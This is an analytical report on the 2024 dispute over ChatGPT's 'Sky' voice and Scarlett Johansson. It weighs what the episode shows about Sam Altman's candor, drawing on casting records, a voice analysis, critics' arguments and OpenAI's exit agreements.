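# The Scarlett Johansson "Sky" voice dispute as evidence about Sam Altman's candor

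## The Sky dispute and OpenAI's May 2024

In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving its chatbot, ChatGPT, a voice that sounded like hers after she had declined an offer to supply one. The voice, called Sky, was one of five that ChatGPT users could choose from, and OpenAI had just used it to demonstrate GPT-4o, a new model that could hold a spoken conversation in an expressive voice. It reminded many listeners of *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film in which a man falls in love with an AI assistant voiced by Johansson. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted the word "her" on X the day OpenAI announced the model. OpenAI denied that the voice imitated Johansson's and withdrew it.

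The dispute began as a story about actors and AI, but it became one about Altman's candor, largely because of the events around it. Six months earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed him for a lack of candor without explaining what it meant. A person can lack candor by making a false statement, but also by leaving something out or giving a misleading hint.

### The board's statement of November 2023

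On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that Altman would leave the company. After a review, it had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the directors in doing their job. The announcement contained no example (OpenAI, 2023). When reporters asked what the alleged lack of candor was about, a company spokesperson did not immediately answer (Associated Press, 2023). Besides Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, the board had four members: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

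Altman was back within five days. Of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, 745 signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever signed the letter and publicly regretted his part in the firing. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board.

None of this settled what Altman had been less than candid about. In December the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. WilmerHale found that the November announcement "accurately recounted" the old board's decision and its reasons. This confirms that the directors acted on a loss of trust, but not that the loss of trust was justified. The firm also found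 that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. It ruled out several other explanations, including concerns about product safety, the pace of development and the company's finances. The summary cited a breakdown in the relationship between Altman and the old board but did not identify any incident that caused it.

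OODA Loop (2024), a technology news site, noted that OpenAI had released the summary but not the report. As Tech Brew summarised it, a New Yorker investigation in April 2026 found that the review had not produced a written report, so OpenAI may have had none to release.

When Johansson spoke out on 20 May 2024, the old board had publicly accused Altman of poor candor but had given no detailed example. Two days later, Vox recalled that the board's phrase had been puzzling when it first appeared, and suggested that some of the issues behind the firing might now be becoming clear. Toner gave some of the board's reasons in a podcast in late May. She said Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told it about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 (Fortune, August 2024).

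### From the first approach to the pause

Most of the exact dates in the Sky dispute come from OpenAI's own account, *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024). The company first posted it on 19 May and added Altman's initial approach to Johansson three days later, after she had made the approach public herself. But her dates closely match OpenAI's, and neither side has disputed the sequence of events.

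Altman spoke with Johansson and her team on 11 September 2023. According to OpenAI, he invited her to become a sixth voice, in addition to the five it had already chosen and recorded, including Sky. Johansson described a bigger role, saying Altman wanted her to voice the system. She said he told her that she could bridge the gap between technology companies and creative people, and that her voice would comfort people uneasy about AI. She declined a week later through her agent, for what she called personal reasons. On 25 September OpenAI launched the five voices: Breeze, Cove, Ember, Juniper and Sky.

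Sky was therefore in public use for more than seven months before anyone at OpenAI had to defend it. The model behind the voice changed in May 2024, which made the conversation sound more lifelike.

Altman contacted Johansson's team again on 10 May 2024. According to OpenAI, he told them about the coming launch and asked whether she might reconsider and become an additional voice in future. Altman and Johansson had not managed to speak when OpenAI presented GPT-4o in a live demonstration on Monday 13 May, three days after the contact by OpenAI's date and two by Johansson's account. The assistant told a story about a robot named Byte and bantered with OpenAI's staff in a way many viewers found flirtatious. Altman posted "her" the same day. He had previously called *Her* his favourite film and praised it as prophetic about how people would talk to AI, according to Allyn's (2024) NPR report,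 *Scarlett Johansson demands answers about the voice for ChatGPT's personal assistant*. The new spoken mode was not yet available to customers, but OpenAI was promising it to paying users within weeks.

That week Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told NPR that the company had not patterned any of its voices on Johansson's performance in the film. She said she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people raised the comparison.

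Johansson had hired lawyers, who sent Altman and OpenAI two letters asking the company to explain in detail how it had created Sky. OpenAI says its conversations with her team began on 15 May. The letters were not cease-and-desist notices and did not begin a lawsuit, which headlines about an actress "forced to hire legal counsel" can obscure.

Shortly before midnight in California on Sunday 19 May, OpenAI announced that it was pausing Sky while it dealt with questions about how it had chosen its voices. In the accompanying post, it wrote that Sky's voice belonged to a different professional actress using her natural speaking voice, and that it would not name her, to protect her privacy. It added that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice".

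### Johansson's statement and Altman's reply

Johansson responded the next day in a statement to NPR, whose reporter Bobby Allyn had asked her representatives what they thought of the demonstration. NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) was the first to report that Altman had been trying to recruit her for months.

Johansson made several claims that need to be judged separately. Both sides agree that Altman approached her and she refused. She also said that Sky sounded so much like her that her closest friends and news outlets could not tell the difference. She wrote that she was in disbelief that Altman "would pursue" such a voice, and said that he had "insinuated that the similarity was intentional" with his one-word post. Finally, she said that OpenAI took Sky down reluctantly, and only because her lawyers had written. OpenAI says it did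 so out of respect for her concerns.

She did not say that OpenAI had cloned her voice or trained a model on recordings of her. Some of the coverage went further. The host who introduced Allyn's radio report told listeners that, according to Johansson, the company had copied her voice, and Gerut (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel*, described Sky as "essentially her vocal clone". The difference affects what anyone would have to prove. Two voices can be alike by coincidence, or because a company chose or directed a performer to sound like a particular person without using that person's recordings.

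Johansson's requests were modest, and she did not demand money in her statement. She wanted to know exactly how OpenAI had made the voice, and she wanted legislation to protect individuals' rights over their work and likeness at a time when, as she said, everyone was grappling with deepfakes.

Altman replied the same day in a four-sentence statement that OpenAI sent to journalists. He wrote that Sky's voice was not Johansson's and that "it was never intended to resemble hers". He said OpenAI had cast the actress behind it before any outreach to Johansson and had paused the voice out of respect for her, and that he was sorry "we didn't communicate better". He did not mention the "her" post or his second approach on 10 May. Casting records and a laboratory comparison of the voices that came out later bear on his denial.

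### The other news of the same fortnight

OpenAI was already in trouble when Johansson's statement appeared. Put in order, the events fall within thirteen days:

- 10 May (Friday): Altman asks Johansson's team whether she will reconsider.
- 13 May (Monday): OpenAI demonstrates GPT-4o; Altman posts "her".
- 14 May: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the heads of the superalignment team, leave.
- 15 May: OpenAI begins talking to Johansson's team about Sky.
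- 17 May: Leike publishes his reasons; Vox reveals the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements.
- 18 May: Altman apologises for a provision in those agreements.
- 19 May (Sunday): OpenAI pauses Sky.
- 20 May: Johansson's statement and Altman's reply.
- 22 May: Vox publishes a second report on the exit terms, and OpenAI promises to change them.

OpenAI had formed the superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to keep AI systems much more capable than people safe and under human control. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. When the team's leaders, Leike and Sutskever, left, Leike wrote only "I resigned." Sutskever, who had been mostly absent from the company since the failed dismissal, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans) that was "both safe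 and beneficial". Altman called him a dear friend.

Three days later he explained himself in a long thread. *OpenAI: Exodus*, from the newsletter thezvi, reprinted it in full. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought the company should put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed security, monitoring and societal impact among the neglected subjects. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Most newspapers quoted his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

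Leike's complaint was about priorities, and he never named Altman or accused anyone of lying. It bears on honesty only where it concerns computing power, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team a 20% share. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation put the actual share at around 1% to 2%, Tech Brew reported. By the end of that week in May the team no longer existed, OpenAI confirmed. The same newsletter listed seven safety researchers who had left within six months, two of whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks.

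Outsiders wondered why so few of these people would talk. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper offered an answer in a Vox article titled *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). The headline contrasted the new voice with the silence of former staff, and the article opened with Altman's "her" post. The article thus linked the two subjects three days before Johansson said anything in public.

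Piper had seen the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. She wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that it existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all of their vested equity, which they had already earned and which for many was worth millions of dollars.

Under the terms on which OpenAI (2024) granted equity, departing employees had 60 days to sign a "release of claims" or lose units that had already vested. Such a release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI's also restricted what employees could say after they left. Paragraph 10 required them to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", with exceptions for a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Paragraph 14, the non-disparagement clause, banned derogatory statements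 about OpenAI to any third party. It had no end date, though it preserved rights that labour law does not allow employees to waive. Paragraph 11 let OpenAI recover the equity, plus its legal fees, from anyone it could show had broken these terms. In return, the first paragraph offered employees only the right to keep the equity they had already earned.

One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence. He declined to sign and gave up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

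OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman acknowledged the provision on X and said it should never have been there, Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Altman also said he had not known about the provision, but the documents in Vox's next report put that in doubt.

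That report, on 22 May, showed how OpenAI had applied the terms. In two cases the company gave departing employees seven days to sign. When they asked for more time, its representatives held to the deadline or warned that not signing could affect their equity. One former employee turned down the first agreement and found a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional company-arranged sales through which staff usually sell their units. He would have kept his equity but had no way to sell it.

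OpenAI responded that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from the ones they had signed, except where the obligation was mutual. It made no firm commitment about tender offers, saying only that former employees had historically been able to sell and that it did not expect this to change. A day later, Fortune (2024) listed Johansson's accusation, the treatment of former employees, and the computing power that the superalignment team never got in a single sentence about Altman's recent troubles.

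## Why critics took the episode as evidence about Altman and about consent

OpenAI's critics said that Altman and his company had misled the public about the Sky voice, and that the company had gone ahead after Johansson said no. Critics often made these charges together, but they need different evidence, because a company can override someone's wishes openly, and it can mislead people about a voice it had every right to use.

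Most of the critics published between 20 and 22 May 2024, when the public had only OpenAI's word that it had hired the actress behind Sky before Altman contacted Johansson. Late on 22 May, The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn't copy Scarlett Johansson's voice for ChatGPT, records show* reported from documents and interviews that OpenAI had hired her months before that contact.

### The omission and the hint

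The candor charge starts with OpenAI's post of 19 May, which denied that Sky imitated Johansson but didn't mention that Altman had tried to hire her. The next day, shortly before Johansson made her statement, Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on how its models behave, told The Verge that the company was talking to Johansson's team "because there seems to be some confusion". Casey Newton quoted the remark the same day in Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* and concluded from Johansson's account that nobody had been confused. Axios' *Scarlett Johansson scandal puts OpenAI's Sam Altman back in the hot seat*, of 22 May, called Altman's two approaches to Johansson "a relevant bit of evidence that the company never shared".

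OpenAI's failure to disclose its talks with Johansson is the strongest part of the case, because it holds however OpenAI made the voice. Anyone judging whether the likeness was an accident would have wanted to know that Altman had been trying to recruit her, most recently a few days before the demonstration. There are innocent reasons to keep a failed negotiation private, and Johansson might well have objected if OpenAI had announced that she had turned it down. Those reasons don't explain Jang's remark as well, since it suggested that the talks concerned a simple mix-up.

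The technology writer Ed Zitron wrote in *Sam Altman Is Full Of Shit* (21 May) that OpenAI had lied to the media several times. He counted as lies both Mira Murati's denial that the voice was meant to sound like Johansson and the line about conversations with Johansson's team. But he wrongly took those conversations to be about bringing her voice to ChatGPT, and he said she had already declined twice, when she had declined once and never got to answer the second approach. With those errors corrected, the line about conversations is misleading because of what it leaves out, and Murati's denial is a lie only if someone at OpenAI intended the likeness and she knew it.

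OpenAI also had warning of the resemblance. Washington Post reporter Nitasha Tiku recalled that when the company played her the Sky voice in September 2023, she told the executive in charge that it sounded like Johansson and asked whether this was intentional. He said no. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted her recollection in *Do Not Mess With Scarlett Johansson*, a post in his newsletter thezvi written before the casting records came out. He also cited OpenAI's March 2024 advice that anyone releasing synthetic voices widely should keep a "no-go voice list" to block those too similar to prominent figures, and wrote that Johansson would have been the first name on such a list.

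Mowshowitz said OpenAI seemed to have violated its own position. That is a little strong, because the advice came six months after Sky's launch and concerned tools for creating new voices. Still, the advice used similarity as its test, and when OpenAI had to defend Sky two months later, it argued from intent instead.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, took Altman's "her" post as proof that the resemblance was no coincidence. In *The OpenAI board was right* (20 May), he called the claim of coincidence a lie and argued that Altman "knew perfectly well what the character sounded like". Altman probably did know by then, but the post is evidence of what he had noticed by May 2024, while OpenAI's denial was about what it had been looking for when it cast the voice in 2023. OpenAI could have chosen the actor for ordinary reasons, and Altman could have noticed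 the resemblance later and enjoyed it.

Newton's version avoids this difficulty because it concerns Altman's conduct in May 2024, not the casting. He pointed out that Altman deliberately drew attention to the likeness, to nearly three million followers, while still trying to win Johansson over. If Altman was trading on the resemblance, the statement he issued a week later was incomplete at best, because it did not mention the post. If Sky had nothing to do with Johansson, his post encouraged people to believe that it did. The criticism fails only if Altman was referring to the film's idea of an assistant one can talk to, and not to its star's voice.

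Some critics thought that reading too generous given how OpenAI's staff had behaved. In *Sam Altman's 'Inconsistent Candor' Is Showing*, published in Gizmodo later in May, Zeff noted that the company's head of audio research used a still from the film as his X profile background. Zeff also called the claim that Sky does not sound like Johansson "literally unbelievable." Altman, however, had said that nobody intended the resemblance, which is harder to refute by listening.

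Mowshowitz was more exact about what the denials left open. He asked whether OpenAI had cast the actress because she sounded like Johansson, whether the actress had been trying to sound like her, whether OpenAI had adjusted the recordings to increase the resemblance, and whether it had trained the system on Johansson's own voice, which he assumed it had not. The casting question is the awkward one for OpenAI, because a company can pick the closest match from its auditions without telling the performer. He argued that with 400 candidates for five places, a close match would not have been hard to find. He repeated the argument after the casting records appeared, and rejected the suggestion that critics in general owed OpenAI an apology.

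### A bad week and an old phrase

Critics gave the dispute over a chatbot's voice weight because of what else had come out that week; on its own, it would have been weak evidence about a chief executive. Newton opened his piece by noting how many times OpenAI had recently had to stop, reverse course and apologise. Axios covered the exit agreements and the troubles of Jan Leike's safety team, and said that Altman and his company had been doing a lot of "explaining and backtracking".

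The exit agreements are the closest parallel. In both cases OpenAI offered a reassurance, and someone outside the company then supplied facts that made it look worse. The departures are a weaker parallel, because Leike had complained about priorities and Ilya Sutskever had made no public complaint. Zitron listed both resignations and the end of the superalignment team alongside the alleged lies, as though they were all the same kind of failing. Zeff added more relevant examples: Altman had said in January that he did not know whether Sutskever was still working at OpenAI, and Murati had said in March that she was not sure whether the company had trained Sora, its video generator, on YouTube videos. Axios thought the vagueness about training data was more important than anything to do with Johansson.

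Axios reported that a growing number of critics were now saying of the old OpenAI board's complaint about Altman's candor, "Oh, this is what you were talking about." Newton wrote, more cautiously, that the charge seemed worth revisiting. Marcus wrote "It's a pattern," linking Sky to Altman's testimony in the US Senate, where Altman had said he held no equity in OpenAI and had not mentioned an indirect stake, and to what Marcus called Altman's lies about the former director Helen Toner.

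The directors had complained about what Altman told them, not what he told the public or an actress, and none of these critics showed that the directors knew about Johansson when they fired him. So Sky cannot explain the firing. It appealed to critics because it was easier to check than any earlier example of the alleged fault. People could play the demonstration, read the one-word post, and then read the denial. However, critics risk counting the same evidence twice. If someone disbelieves OpenAI about Sky because of the exit agreements, their evidence is about the agreements, and they cannot also count Sky as a separate lie.

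Within days, Toner provided better evidence by giving the board's own examples. Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, relied on her account and did not mention Johansson, although he referred in general terms to lies he had listed earlier. On 29 May, a week after the casting records became public, Fortune (2024) still cited Johansson. It wrote that Toner's remarks might in isolation pass for sour grapes, but that they came after "similarly damaging accusations" from Leike and Johansson.

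The critics also drew different conclusions from the episode. Marcus and Zitron considered Altman a habitual liar, and Zitron advised people to stop listening to him altogether. Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "lying its ass off", though he put it as a question. Axios wrote that a company that asks the world to trust AI has a problem if people stop trusting the company. Axios expected Altman to survive, partly because the new board was much less likely than the old one to challenge him.

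Newton did not believe OpenAI's explanation either, but he wrote mainly about the company's character since Altman's return. He thought OpenAI had gone ahead with the demonstration to upstage Google, whose annual developer conference began the next day. He said a lab founded to pursue safety now told "a story about winning at all costs". These criticisms could be right even if no one deliberately lied about Sky.

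### A refusal treated as an obstacle

The Atlantic published the fullest version of the other charge. Warzel (2024), in *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game* (21 May), treated Johansson's story as a small example of how companies build generative AI. By Johansson's account, Altman had asked, she had refused, and the company had gone ahead. Warzel argued that AI companies similarly collect writing, images and other work from the internet, generally without asking the people who made it, and are evasive about what they used. Charlie Warzel attributed this evasiveness to a belief that superintelligence is too important to wait for copyright or credit.

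Warzel supported this with examples unrelated to voices. He quoted an OpenAI engineer, Jeff Wu, who had said on video that it was "kind of deeply unfair" for a small group to build AI and take everyone's jobs while others could do nothing to stop it. A technology executive told him that publishers' licensing deals with AI companies were like a hostage situation, because publishers expected the companies to scrape their sites anyway and took what fee they could get. If that is right, asking for permission means little, because the companies would take the work even if the publishers refused.

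He thought OpenAI was open about this attitude, writing that Altman and the company "have been candid on this front". His complaint was that the company announces what it is doing and dares people to object, whereas Marcus's was that Altman conceals what he is doing. In an interview on NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy* (2024), broadcast on 25 May but apparently recorded before the casting records appeared, Warzel explained why the story had held people's attention. People reasoned that if a company would do this to a rich and famous actress, it would readily do it to them.

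Others put the charge in everyday terms. Marcus wrote that the whole affair was "really about consent" and that "no means no". Allison Morrow began *Shocking*, a CNN analysis from the same week, with "A woman rejected a man's request, twice, and he responded like a child." But a few lines later she wrote, correctly, that OpenAI released the model before Johansson could refuse a second time.

In 2010 Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that good founders have a streak of "naughtiness" and singled out Altman as the best example. The website Defector took this to mean a willingness to break rules when it benefits them, and saw the same habit in Sky and in a business that it said was built on "stealing and aggregating other people's work".

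All these accounts depend on the claim that Altman asked Johansson, she refused, and OpenAI then made a voice like hers. Warzel wrote that the company "debuted Sky" two days after the second approach, and Mowshowitz's list of undisputed facts contains the same mistake. Sky had been available since 25 September 2023, a week after Johansson declined. A week is very little time to find an actress, record her and build a synthetic voice, so the dates were already evidence against the claim that OpenAI hired a replacement out of spite or need.

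They also weaken the comparison several critics drew with Bette Midler, who won a ruling against Ford for hiring an impersonator to sing in a 1980s commercial. Ford looked for the impersonator only after Midler had refused to sing in the commercial herself.

A narrower complaint still holds after the correction. OpenAI kept Sky in service after Johansson had declined, although at least one reporter had told it whom the voice resembled. It then chose Sky to present its most important product of the year, just after Altman had asked her to reconsider. Tufekci (2024), summarising Johansson's account in *Scarlett Johanson's voice isn't only thing AI is after*, wrote that the company did not even wait for her official "no". OpenAI should have waited if it thought it needed her agreement, and the timing of the request is peculiar if it thought it did not. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property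 lawyer, told the Washington Post that the company would have to explain that timing.

### The actress who said yes

The actress who voiced Sky had consented to the work. The Washington Post did not name her but published a statement she provided through her agent. She wrote that the backlash at times "feels personal being that it's just my natural voice", and that nobody who knew her well had ever compared her to Johansson. She said she had been well informed about what the job would involve. She called the work "honestly kind of scary territory" for a conventional voice actor, but saw it as an inevitable step.

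Jang told the newspaper that she had looked for actors who were eager to work on an AI product. She played them synthetic versions of their own voices so they could hear how lifelike the result would be, and "gave them an out" if it made them uncomfortable. OpenAI said it paid each actor above top-of-market rates and would keep paying for as long as it used their voices, so withdrawing Sky may have cost the actress money.

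Her account seriously weakens the comparison with training data. The woman whose voice became Sky auditioned, heard a sample, had a chance to leave and took the fee, whereas AI companies mostly never asked the writers and artists whose work they scraped. Warzel had allowed for something like this when he wrote that Johansson's accusations would confirm people's suspicions "if true". If the principle some critics were trying to state rested on resemblance alone, it would also unfairly require an actress who happens to sound like a star to get the star's permission to sell her own voice.

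Mowshowitz, who thought Johansson had a strong legal case, cared about whether a company appropriates someone's identity, and especially whether it tries to fool people. By that standard, the Sky actress's consent answers the charge that OpenAI stole a voice, but it doesn't settle whether Altman used her work to suggest an association with Johansson. The actress had agreed to be a voice of ChatGPT, but it is not obvious that she had agreed to have Altman greet its demonstration with the title of a Johansson film.

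### After the casting records

Few critics visibly changed their minds, but some adjusted their views. The technology blogger behind Daring Fireball did so most plainly in *OpenAI Shows Records and Plays Recordings for Washington Post* (2024). On 23 May he admitted he had been suspicious, and wrote that the records seemed to clear OpenAI of lying about the actress while training the voice on Johansson. He added that the company might still be in legal trouble.

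Rani Molla of Sherwood News wrote on 21 May that OpenAI "needlessly tried" to make its chatbot sound like the assistant in *Her*. In a later article, *OpenAI hired the actress who is not Scarlett Johansson to voice "Sky"*, Molla reported the earlier hiring and guessed that Altman may have approached Johansson because he had noticed the similarity and feared it would get the company into trouble. If so, his denial of any intent would be true, but he would have known about the problem since September.

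The records did little to change the view of one Washington Post columnist who had already reached a conclusion. Roberts updated her column, *What Scarlett Johansson vs. ChatGPT says about AI*, to say that the paper's later reporting supported OpenAI's account that the voice belonged to a different actress. She still called it fantastical that the similarity was "just a coincidence", and still concluded that OpenAI had shown it would replicate a celebrity's voice "with or without consent". A reader can share her doubt about the coincidence, but her conclusion about consent goes beyond what the updated column conceded.

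Johansson does not seem to have been won over either. *Black Widow Scarlett Johansson bites back* (Berger, 2024) reported that in July 2024 she said Altman would make a good Marvel villain. This was a joke from an actor who had played a Marvel hero for years, and it adds no evidence to her statement.

The critics' judgment of Altman has also lasted. When Gizmodo covered the New Yorker's 2026 investigation of him, it listed whether Johansson's performance had inspired the voice among the subjects on which he had published contradictory statements. His May 2024 statements, a denial and the one-word post "her", contradict each other only if the post was about Johansson's voice.

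## OpenAI's defence and what the evidence shows

OpenAI's defence was mostly about the order of events. The company said it had cast and recorded the actress behind Sky before Altman contacted Johansson, that Mira Murati chose the voices while Altman was travelling, and that Sky was the actress's own natural voice. If that timing is right, OpenAI did not go looking for a substitute after Johansson refused.

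This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI copied Johansson, but a weaker one to the charge about candor, because OpenAI could have found the actress honestly and still misled people about the resemblance later.

### How OpenAI cast the voice

OpenAI says its casting agency and casting directors put out a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. Applicants recorded ChatGPT's answers to ordinary requests, such as help with travel plans. The casting team cut the list to 14 that month and narrowed it further before presenting its favourites to OpenAI, where an internal team chose five. The actors flew to San Francisco to record in June and July.

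On this account, OpenAI's staff chose from at most 14 voices, after outside casting directors had rejected the rest of the 400 candidates. The two rounds of cuts weaken some critics' argument that OpenAI could easily have found a close match for Johansson among the 400. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted a soundalike would have had to tell the casting directors, or hope that one survived the cuts.

Joanne Jang told The Washington Post that she had made Murati the sole decision-maker to protect the artistic choices of the casting office and of a film director OpenAI had hired to help develop the assistant's personality. She said Altman was on a world tour for much of the process and was not closely involved. Murati gave a matching account a few weeks later in a live interview with Kara Swisher (Swisher (2024), *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears*). Murati said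 that she had already picked Sky when Altman contacted Johansson, that she and Altman had not discussed it, and that they "weren't entirely coordinated".

The Wall Street Journal's *Behind the Scenes of Scarlett Johansson's Battle With OpenAI* (2024) supports this from other sources. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that few people at OpenAI knew Altman had approached Johansson, and that some who worked directly on the voices did not. So Murati may have been sincere when she denied any connection with Johansson in the week of the demonstration, but Altman himself knew about the approach.

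### What the newspapers could check

The Washington Post published the first outside evidence on 22 May 2024. Its reporters had seen the casting flier, which invited non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had warm, engaging and charismatic voices. They found no request for a Johansson soundalike in the documents, and the people they interviewed about the casting recalled none. OpenAI hired the actress who voiced Sky in June 2023, according to the documents, recordings, casting directors and the actress's agent. The agent said the actress had confirmed that OpenAI never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. The reporters heard brief recordings of her first voice test and thought her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

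The Journal also reviewed internal documents in which OpenAI asked for male, female and non-binary voices, and for "Someone you instantly trust and feel a kinship with. Nothing 'put on.'" The last phrase helps OpenAI a little, since an actress imitating a film star would be putting something on.

All this evidence has limits. OpenAI supplied documents in answer to the Post's questions and could choose which ones to hand over. Jang worked for OpenAI, and the casting directors had worked on the project. The agent spoke anonymously, citing her client's safety, and passed on what the actress had told her. According to the Journal, the actors had signed non-disclosure agreements, so they were not free to talk about the job.

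These weaknesses do little to undermine the evidence for the dates. OpenAI would have needed the agent and the casting directors to lie too, at a time when Johansson's lawyers were already writing letters. The weaknesses matter more for the evidence about intent. Even if the actress is telling the truth that nobody mentioned Johansson to her, she cannot know what the people choosing between recordings said to each other.

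The documents that the two newspapers described concern the casting and recording in 2023, but the dispute was over a demonstration in May 2024. OpenAI wrote that the actors had since done additional work for GPT-4o's voice capabilities. Murati insisted to The Verge that OpenAI had had these voices for a while, but she also repeated a remark by a woman in the launch audience, who thought she might not have recognised the voice because it now had "so much personality and tonality". OpenAI could have cast Sky without thinking of Johansson and moved the performance closer to *Her* a year later. Nothing in the published records suggests that it did, but they do not cover the period when this would have happened.

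### What the voice analysis measured

NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* reported the best attempt to measure the similarity rather than rely on listeners' impressions. At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University used several AI models to compare Sky's audio from OpenAI's demonstrations with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky's than 98% of the other actresses' voices were.

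Johansson was in the top 2% of the 600 actresses in the sample for similarity to Sky, so about a dozen were roughly as close to Sky as she was, or closer. The models often rated two of them, Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell, as more similar to Sky than Johansson.

The researchers also found differences. Sky's pitch was slightly higher and Johansson's voice slightly breathier. Sky was more expressive than Johansson in *Her*, and far more expressive than she is in ordinary speech. But they estimated that the two voices would come from vocal tracts (the throat, mouth and nasal passages) of identical length. Visar Berisha, who led the work, concluded that the voices were "similar but likely not identical".

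The laboratory's comparison shows that Johansson's friends heard a real resemblance, and that Jang went too far when she told the Post that Sky sounded nothing like Johansson. But it cannot show whether OpenAI intended the resemblance, because the same audio would have produced the same results either way.

The likeness can still somewhat raise the odds that OpenAI was seeking a voice like Johansson's. As a crude estimate, if half of the 14 shortlisted actors were women, and each had a one-in-fifty chance of matching Johansson as closely as Sky does, the chance of at least one such match would be about 13%. The true figure is probably higher, because OpenAI had asked for warm and charismatic voices, and film stars tend to have them. An accidental likeness would therefore be a modest coincidence. Hathaway's and Russell's scores are slight evidence against a deliberate match, since a search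 aimed at Johansson might have produced a voice that more consistently matched her best.

A second test examined whether OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice. Rijul Gupta, who runs the deepfake-detection company DeepMedia, found no match between Sky and Johansson's real voice and thought cloning very unlikely, though he told IT Brew (*Synthetic media expert finds no voice match*) that only OpenAI knew what it had used. His finding and the recordings of the actress who voiced Sky are strong evidence against cloning. But they do not refute Johansson's complaint, because a company can wrong a performer by imitating her voice without copying any recording, as Bette Midler's case against Ford established.

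### Where the two sides differ

Altman and Johansson agree on the main events, and some of their differences are trivial, such as whether he approached her the second time two days before the demonstration, as she wrote in the statement that Quartz reprinted, or three. They differ more on what the job was. Her phrase, "to voice the current ChatGPT 4.0 system", sounds like the lead role, and perhaps like replacing the voices that OpenAI had recorded, while OpenAI spoke only of a sixth voice. People close to Altman told the Journal that he wanted her as an additional voice or to promote the product. Sky looks more like a substitute for Johansson if she was to be the voice of ChatGPT than if she was to be one of six, because in that case OpenAI didn't need to replace her when she refused. Altman may well have made the role sound grander when trying to recruit a film star than OpenAI did when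 describing it afterwards, but no outsider has a record of the conversation.

The Journal's sources said Altman first contacted Johansson's agent, Bryan Lourd, in mid-August 2023, about four weeks before the 11 September conversation that begins OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI's defence still holds, because the actress had finished or nearly finished recording by then. But its "before any outreach" claim now depends on a gap of weeks between the recording sessions and the first contact, which is shorter than OpenAI's dates suggest.

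The two sides also describe the end of the dispute differently. Johansson described her lawyers' letters as requests for an explanation. According to the Journal, the first letter, on 15 May, also asked OpenAI to stop using the voice. OpenAI's lawyers offered the names of the casting directors but not of the actress, and Sky stayed in service until 19 May, the day of the second letter. That sequence favours Johansson's view that OpenAI withdrew the voice reluctantly.

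OpenAI's published account, which at first left out the approaches to Johansson, also changed that week. Altman acknowledged "outreach" in a statement to the Associated Press on 20 May, as Fortune (2024) reported. Two days later, OpenAI added the dates of the approaches to its post and noted the change at the top. The post is still dated 19 May, so a reader who skips the note could think OpenAI had disclosed the approaches along with its denial.

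The omission is odd because the September date helps OpenAI by showing that the casting came first. A company thinking only about whether it had copied anyone would have wanted to publish the date at once. OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for leaving it out, but it may also have seen that its denial of imitating Johansson would sound much less convincing if people knew it had approached her twice.

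### Three explanations compared

There are three broad explanations for Sky's resemblance to Johansson. OpenAI may have cast the voice actress as a soundalike, it may have cast her independently and later noticed and exploited the likeness, or it may never have noticed the likeness. The comparison below is this report's own; none of the reporters tested the explanations against each other in this way.

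| Evidence | Cast as a soundalike | Cast independently, likeness later exploited | Likeness never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call in May 2023, recording in June and July | Possible, if the aim was unwritten | Fits | Fits |
| Approach of August and September 2023 | Fits if Sky was a stopgap | Fits | Fits |
| Press comparison in September 2023 | Fits | Fits | Contradicts it |
| Approach of 10 May 2024 | Fits | Fits well | Requires a coincidence |
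| The "her" post | Fits | Fits well | Fits if Altman meant only the film |
| Murati's denial | She lied, or others hid the aim from her | Fits if she spoke only of the casting | Fits |
| Outreach dates added on 22 May | Fits | Fits | Slightly awkward |
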